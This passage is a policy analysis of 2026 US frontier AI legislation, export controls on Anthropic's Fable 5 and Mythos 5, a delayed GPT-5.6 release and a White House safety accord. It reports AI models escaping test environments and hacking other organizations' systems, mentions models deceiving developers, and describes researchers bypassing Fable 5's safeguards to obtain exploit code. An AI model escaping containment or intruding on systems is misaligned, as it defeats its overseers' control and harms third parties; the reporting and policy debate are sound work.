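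The draft was in some respects wider than the state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it counted an event as a critical safety incident even if nobody was harmed, but left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. It would also have overridden state rules on AI development, possibly including three laws written specifically for frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

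In July an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers to share. That same week Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. In the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), co-sponsor Scott Franklin stressed that it covered only the few companies building the most powerful models. The hack did not give rise to the bill, most of which dated from June. Its effect is clearer in the proposals that followed. *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* (Office of Rep. Lieu) describes a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down and to keep forensic records of failures. The bill would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia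 (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models and for a committee vote in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

People building the models were also worried. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they urged Washington to support international work on technical and institutional means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow development, not for a slowdown or for licensing. In response, Whitesides is co-leading a bill that would have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop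 their successors but would not require anyone to obtain permission.

By September, leaders of both parties were alarmed. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning of the threat to humanity. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 16 September, a bipartisan group in the House called on its leaders to act at once (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Members pleaded with Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session. Congress still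 had not passed a frontier AI law by the November election.

### What the companies asked for

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that he supported creating an agency to license AI projects above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke those licenses. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

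The company's blueprint of June 2026 falls between those positions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes its three parts: writing existing and pending state rules into federal law and then overriding the states, making CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models, and preparing society for attacks through work on computing, biodefense and cybersecurity. Federal evaluation would be mandatory, but this would not amount to licensing because the government would get no power to block a model.

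Within nine hours on Saturday, 12 September 2026, leaders of the four biggest American AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives their statements in order. The statements differ greatly in how much they commit anyone to.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went first. In an essay, he asked frontier laboratories to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and said Anthropic would give this access whether or not others did. He also wanted democratic governments to help the companies coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman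 agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", promised evaluators the same access and welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, though he thought the companies need not wait for one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and the details needed work.

In these accounts, none of the four asked Congress to require them to get permission before training or releasing a model. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise their appeal would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to steer their own regulator. His test is too simple, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, which is the usual reason to want a rule that binds everyone. But he was right that companies give up very little by endorsing regulation in general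 terms, and Anthropic's legislative draft soon gave his suspicion some support.

On 16 October, Politico published that draft, which Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

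Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers Anthropic's draft bill weaker than FRONTIER and perhaps weaker than having no new law. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm of a blocking order to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Outside evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the laboratory they were checking, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security,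 containment failures and automated AI research.

Some of this has a reasonable motive. Hashim describes a company that wanted protection from a capricious executive branch that had targeted it. An official who can refuse a license can use that power to punish a firm for unrelated reasons, and review by a judge protects against this. But under the draft, a court case about an imminent catastrophe would put the burden of proof on the government and give its experts no deference, and the case could easily still be under way when the catastrophe happened.

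### The bills compared

By early December 2026 there were three leading bills. Trahan had revised FRONTIER. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The table compares these bills with Anthropic's October draft and the bill to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September.

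| Bill | What needs permission | Who tests | Who can block a model | Penalties, state laws and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Nothing a developer does, but auditors need a license | Independent verification organizations | Commerce Department | July text: up to $1 million per violation per day, and overrides state frontier laws. Revised text: keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR | Releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organizations | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Keeps stronger state laws |
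| SAFE AI | No separate license, but models must pass government tests before internal use or release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Civil penalties and liability to third parties. States may go further. Emergency powers start almost at once, most duties after 18 months |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Public deployment, after the developer has submitted a plan. No permission available for superintelligence | New Department of Artificial Intelligence reviews plans | The same department | Pauses advanced AI development until the department issues rules |
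| Anthropic draft | Nothing | Evaluators who certify themselves | Federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Overrides state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

Only MONITOR and the Sanders–Casar bill contain a full license. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as turning the Trump administration's current practice of approving releases into law. SAFE AI would work much like a license for the companies it covers, because they would have to submit to tests and meet government standards before using a model, even internally. The difference matters mainly when the government is slow to decide or doesn't respond. A developer under MONITOR would have to keep waiting, while under SAFE AI the release would go ahead unless the Commerce Secretary stopped it, much as a new drug could be sold under the 1938 law unless the FDA objected.

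The FRONTIER Act would license auditors but not developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* gives the bill's purpose as federal oversight of both development and deployment. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists the tools for this, which are mostly disclosure and checking. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it and tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce about serious incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and the largest would have to hire verifiers. The deadline for incident reports fell from fifteen days in the June draft to 72 hours in July, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July bill would also create a public register of large developers that names their true owners.

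Of the three leading bills, only SAFE AI deals directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much the company puts into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. These powers go far beyond those in any state law, and Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use them to forbid fully automated AI research.

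The Sanders–Casar bill goes further. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and also AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Those characteristics include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions. Existing chatbots can deceive people in experiments, so a court that read the list literally might find that the ban covered products already on sale. The Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic group, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. The bill's practical effect may be to make MONITOR look moderate.

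### China, money and the states

Opponents most often argue that a slowdown would let China catch up. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and promised to keep the American lead. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and that going further would create a serious security risk. This is a strong argument against an open-ended pause such as the one Sanders and Casar propose. It is much weaker against a license that delays each release by a few weeks, as long as the lead is longer than that and the developer can keep working during the examination. A license for training or internal use would delay the research itself, giving China more opportunity to catch up.

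Industry election spending was meant to deter politicians from supporting strict AI rules. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed such rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, in early 2026. According to Transformer's November analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the industry's groups did poorly in the midterms and the pro-safety groups did well, although AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The threat of industry spending therefore looks weaker than it did, but it remains, and Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending in the 2028 campaign to be far larger than in 2026. Companies also lobby on the details of bills, which few voters follow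 and where a changed definition can exempt a whole product.

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, has held up legislation more than either of these. Companies dislike following different rules in different states, so for a time a single national standard was the main thing Congress could offer them in exchange for accepting regulation. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. When the June 2026 draft proposed a three-year freeze, Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Democrats object that preemption removes protections, and some Republicans object that it takes power from the states.

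All three leading bills now leave stronger state laws in place. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Leaving state laws in place wins over some Republicans but may lose others. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The companies also have less reason to support a federal law if they must still follow state ones. That could change if several large states pass strict and conflicting rules, because the companies would then gain more from a compromise in Congress.

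### Would a law passed now aim at the wrong thing?

A more careful objection is that AI may need rules, but legislators don't yet know which ones. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, opposed SB 1047 because he thought the law should regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, he and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier rules should apply to the companies doing the most advanced research, because the features that distinguish a dangerous model keep changing. Ball has also drafted a federal transparency statute, so he doesn't oppose all federal legislation. Yudkowsky raised an early version of this objection in 2001, when he worried that Congress would choose whatever rules sounded most plausible.

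Events in 2026 partly support Ball. After the July hack, Subramanyam was dissatisfied with the existing text, and in August he was asking for containment rules. No major congressional bill directly addressed automated AI research, now one of the companies' biggest worries, until SAFE AI. If Congress had passed the June draft and stopped there, the law would have missed a good deal. But lawmakers also learned quickly and acted on some of the criticism. Coverage under FRONTIER now depends partly on how much a company spends on developing AI, which is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended.

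The objection is strongest against a rigid statute. SAFE AI would let CAISI adjust limits as the technology changes, whereas Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organization, said that if Congress overrides state safety laws it should at least create rules that "can evolve in time". But flexibility gives an agency broad power that a hostile administration could abuse or a friendly one could leave unused. American courts also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, so Congress would have to spell out the powers it means to give. Doing so would still take less foresight than writing the tests themselves into the statute.

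### The votes

Every bill in the table that has reached Congress will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes first. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it has to start over. FRONTIER went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the science committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Each committee can rewrite a bill or never vote on it. Creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence would be even harder, since existing committees would have to give up some of their oversight authority.

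Democrats won both chambers by wide margins in November and take control in January. They will then choose the committee chairs and decide what reaches the floor, whereas in September members could only plead with the Speaker. But they will still need Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Without those 60 votes, a minority can block a bill by talking, or threatening to talk, without limit, a tactic known as the filibuster. Democrats held 47 seats before the election, counting two independents, and would have had to gain 13 to reach 60 alone. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but Senate rules confine them to taxes and spending, so a licensing system would not qualify.

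The president then has to sign the bill. If he vetoes it, Congress can override him only with two thirds of those voting in each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress has overridden fewer than one in twenty vetoes. Trump issued ten in his first term, and Congress overrode only his veto of the annual defense bill, which members of both parties feel they have to pass. Attaching AI rules to the defense bill is therefore a more promising route than a separate statute, although supporters of preemption tried this in 2025 and failed.

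It is hard to say whether Trump would veto a licensing law. He told the United Nations that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI, which suggests that he would. But his administration already approves releases without a statute, which Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls a de facto licensing system, so he can hardly object to the basic idea of approval. I would be surprised if he welcomed the limits that come with a statute, such as published standards, deadlines and appeals, because he can already hold up a model and has little to gain from a law that restricts when he can do so. The companies have more to gain from such limits, and their wish for predictable treatment could make them better allies of a licensing law than their public statements suggest.

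### Does anything pass before a disaster?

California and New York both enacted AI safety laws without a catastrophe, so it is false that such laws pass only after a disaster. The two laws don't disprove the narrower claim that licensing won't pass before a disaster, because neither state adopted a license. In New York, the governor removed the part of the bill that came closest to one. No American legislature has yet required developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model.

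Still, the events of 2026 suggest that the premise draws too sharp a line between disaster and no disaster. The July hack killed nobody. In June, the main proposals in Congress combined outside audits with weaker state laws. By December, they were a bill for full licensing and another that could limit the speed of AI research. That shift took no more than incidents like the hack and warnings from people inside the companies. The ozone hole had a similar effect in 1985, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol within two years, while Congress has so far produced only drafts.

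A federal law with mandatory outside testing and an emergency power to block a model now seems quite possible in 2027 or 2028, probably as part of a larger bill. A full license is less likely without another serious incident, because it would need the same Republican votes and presidential signature while requiring more of companies. Trahan has said that Congress must act "before the next major incident", according to Capitol Releases. The law would also have to take effect in time, and if SAFE AI became law in June 2027, most of its duties would not begin until December 2028.

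## How the United States came to approve AI releases without a licensing law

On 12 June 2026, eight days after Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models. The department did this without any new law. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Two weeks later OpenAI held back a new model at the government's request.

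### From Mythos to an executive order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with an exceptional ability to find flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic argued that a broad release would probably lead to what Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) calls a "cybersecurity nightmare". Anthropic instead gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first.

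The first limits on Mythos were therefore Anthropic's own. The government later adopted Anthropic's pattern, in which a short list of trusted partners gets a model before the public does.

On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to examine their models before release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that examiners can see what the underlying model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Five leading developers had now accepted government testing, which is a smaller concession than agreeing to delay a release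 until the results are in.

On 21 May, President Trump abruptly called off the signing of an executive order on AI, saying he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. The Federal Register published it on 5 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

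Most of the order concerns the defense of government computers. In Section 3, on new models, Trump gave several departments sixty days to produce a voluntary framework and a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, would then decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model still in development was covered. They could give the government access to it for up to thirty days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.

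This definition is narrower than the name suggests, because the test measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order also limits the government's own early access to thirty days but sets no limit on how long the trusted partners may have a model before the public gets it, a gap that became important within the month.

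Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but they can still use their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order was signed.

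### Why an export control could remove a model from sale

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different protections. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

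Under American export law, the Commerce Department controls software and technical information as well as physical goods. It also counts sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. If a firm in California shows a controlled design to a visiting Canadian engineer, the department treats that as an export to Canada.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter. Normally the department publishes a list of controlled items and exporters check their products against it. An is-informed letter notifies a single company that a particular item now needs a license, and the duty applies at once, with no draft rule or public comment. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the department cited two legal grounds in the letter. These were a provision of the Export Control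 Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that the danger was exploitation by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

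The order allowed American customers to keep using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting everyone out. The export control worked as a recall partly because people could sign up for chatbots without proving their nationality. A developer that checked passports could have kept serving Americans, though it would still have lost its foreign market and locked some of its own researchers out of their work.

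Mayer Brown found the legal theory novel at almost every step. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its trained parameters or source code, as controlled technology. Customers of Fable 5 receive neither the parameters nor the code. They send text to a model on a server and get text back. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which implies that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown did think that the reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for its concern.

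Anthropic complied, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute. This kind of claim matters because the 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. The department lifted the controls before the end of the month, so the courts may never rule on its legal theory. If they don't, the department could still use that theory to control the next model.

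### How the June controls ended

The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic checked the report and wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit, and all of those models stayed on sale.

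Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can check it. It is harder to tell whether the demonstration was what worried officials. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with a safeguard added, and a small flaw in the safeguard matters more when the underlying model is the most capable at hacking of any available. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no ability specific to Mythos. The administration's account emphasizes the company's behavior more than the flaw. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and complained of a loss of trust.

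The department removed the controls in two stages. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. This let a set of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use the model again. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

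Anthropic had to give something in return. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with its evaluators, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. A licensing law might well require the same things from applicants.

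The department could also take the permission back. According to Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody outside can read

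OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, but it began with a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. "Bad news," Altman wrote on social media. OpenAI called the limited preview a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later releases.

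On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this formalized government approval of public releases. The wait had been only twelve days, but it came from a request to OpenAI and had no basis in the executive order. Officials had not yet finished the voluntary framework, and the order sets out no procedure for approving the expansion of a release from trusted partners to the public.

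In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what was in it. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot look up which models developers have submitted since then, how long each review took or whether officials have refused one, and must rely on what companies and officials choose to announce. Hashim and colleagues still called the practice current when they wrote about the MONITOR Act, so it seems to have continued.

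### The September accord

The administration's next public step was much milder. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The six companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign the accord.

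*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. This monitoring covers biological, chemical and cyberattack risks, and the company should also make sure that its models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them too. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

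The wording on break-ins was a response to events that summer. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord is not legally binding on the companies. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord does mention that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads as leaving room for a tougher federal regime. Participants disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

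In early October the administration launched the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to put the accord into practice. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. An industry body of this kind can enforce its rules. The one that oversees American stockbrokers, for example, can fine and expel them, but a federal agency supervises it under a statute, and Clayton has no such statute for AI.

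The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

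### Does the label fit?

The table sets the three main episodes against the parts of the definition of a license.

| Part of the definition | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | GPT-5.6, June and July | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer must have permission | Yes, an export license for any foreign user | No legal duty, but OpenAI waited | No |
| Permission comes before release | No, the order came three days after release | Yes, in practice | No |
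| It covers training or internal use | Only by shutting out foreign employees | No | Companies promise to monitor training, but need no permission |
| The government can refuse or withdraw it | Yes, and it did | Untested, because OpenAI agreed | No |

For 18 days in June, Anthropic was subject to a legal licensing requirement, though it was written for exports. The release of GPT-5.6 is the better example of de facto licensing, because OpenAI waited for an approval that no law required. The accord is not a form of licensing.

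Whether "de facto licensing" describes the whole system depends on why companies cooperate. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy convincingly explains how a voluntary scheme becomes hard to refuse. Early access to a strong model is valuable, and so is a say in which partners receive it. The benchmark is classified, so a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. A participating company may also hope to avoid harsher rules later. A developer could instead stay away and bet that the government will do nothing, but Reddy thinks this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic. The Defense Department had also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company raised concerns about the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

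The Center for American Progress goes further and treats the June controls as an implicit threat to every later model. OpenAI almost certainly noticed them, but it already had a testing agreement with CAISI and a stake in good relations with the government, so it might have agreed to a short delay anyway. The clearest evidence would come from a developer that refused a request and still released its model. No such case is known, so the label is accurate for GPT-5.6 and a reasonable inference for later models.

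### Speed, secrecy and favoritism

The best argument for the arrangement is that it let the government act in time. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, when Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, once Anthropic had a fix. An agency that had to write a formal rule would have been slower both to impose the controls and to lift them.

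Supporters can also argue that the NSA can compare a model's abilities with the tools and targets of foreign intelligence services, which no private auditor can do. The NSA can hardly publish that comparison, and keeping the test secret also prevents developers from training a model to pass it. But outsiders cannot tell whether a classified reason is a good one. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It added that if the government recalled every model with a narrow flaw in its safeguards, new releases would stop across the industry.

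Critics object most to the lack of a licensing statute. Without one, developers have no published standard for what they must prove, officials have no deadline, and refusals can't be appealed. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no right enforceable in court. A defender could answer that the export statute is an act of Congress that deliberately gives the executive wide discretion over national security. That is a fair defense of action in a real emergency involving foreign spies, but not of a standing practice of approving every important release. The defense is weakest when officials act through requests, because a court then has nothing to overturn.

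That discretion raises fears of favoritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic one, or that delays a company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family has invested. In practice, Anthropic, which was fighting the Defense Department in court, received a binding order and lost 18 days, while OpenAI received a request and lost 12. This may have been unequal treatment, but it could also be because Fable 5 was already on sale when someone reported a flaw in it, so officials had to stop sales, whereas they only had to postpone the release of GPT-5.6. If officials had published their reasons, it would be easier to tell which explanation is right.

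The arrangement is also easy to undo. Lutnick imposed the controls with one letter and removed them with another, and a new president could quickly revoke the executive order, as Trump did with the AI order that President Biden signed in 2023. This flexibility is useful while officials are still learning what to ask for, but it gives companies less reason to plan around the rules. It also makes the rules easy for a lax government to drop or a hostile one to tighten.

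These critics accept that the government should have some power to restrict AI models. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. When Anthropic announced that it had switched off its models, it wrote in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. Much of the dispute in Washington is therefore about procedure, which is easier to compromise on than whether the government may block a model at all.

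### What a reluctant government did without a disaster

These events are hard to reconcile with the objection that no government would act before a disaster. The administration was openly hostile to AI regulation, and Trump had backed out of signing a voluntary scheme as late as 21 May. Three weeks later it stopped the sale of the world's most capable public model. This was 66 days after the Mythos announcement, and nobody had died. The controls on older technologies in the earlier comparison took a median of six years from their triggers. Those were mostly treaties, and one letter to one company is a far smaller step, though still more than skeptics had allowed for.

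The government moved quickly because it relied on an existing export law, testing agreements that companies had already signed, and the kind of staged release that Anthropic had already chosen for Mythos. None of these provides what a permanent regime needs, such as public criteria or a regulator with its own budget.

The government controlled little beyond the release of finished models. Anthropic had trained Mythos without asking anyone. A rule about releases would not have prevented the July hack of Hugging Face, because the OpenAI model escaped during testing. Export law could in principle apply earlier, during development. Mayer Brown notes that, on a broad reading of the June letter, a company might need a license for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI systems, and frontier laboratories employ many. The department has not tried this, and the requirement would depend on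 who worked at a laboratory, regardless of how dangerous its systems were. The accord covers training and more kinds of risk, but it has no legal force.

Cyberattacks were also an unusually easy danger to start with. Anyone can check whether a model has found a real flaw in a browser, the NSA already employed people who understood the results, and companies such as Apple and JPMorganChase wanted the flaws fixed. It is harder to show that a model deceives its developers or speeds up the design of its successor, because neither can be demonstrated as clearly as working attack code. The events of June are therefore weak evidence that officials would move as fast against those dangers.

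Such a letter also works better on some developers than others. Anthropic could obey within hours because it ran the models for its customers and could shut off access. If it had already published the models' parameters, as developers of open-weight models do, the letter would have come too late. A letter also could not have stopped Kimi K2.7, because its Chinese developer does not need US permission to serve the rest of the world.

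These arrangements depend on one administration and on a president whose position has shifted. In a little over four months, Trump abandoned an order, signed a softer one, let his Commerce Department impose the strictest control any American developer had faced, and then praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". At the accord's launch, the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A developer planning a release for 2027 cannot know which of these policies will apply.

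## Binding AI rules already in force in the European Union and China

The European Union and China have both adopted binding rules for general-purpose AI without a catastrophe to prompt them. China's rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, nine months after the launch of ChatGPT. The EU's AI Act became law a year later, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for the largest models.

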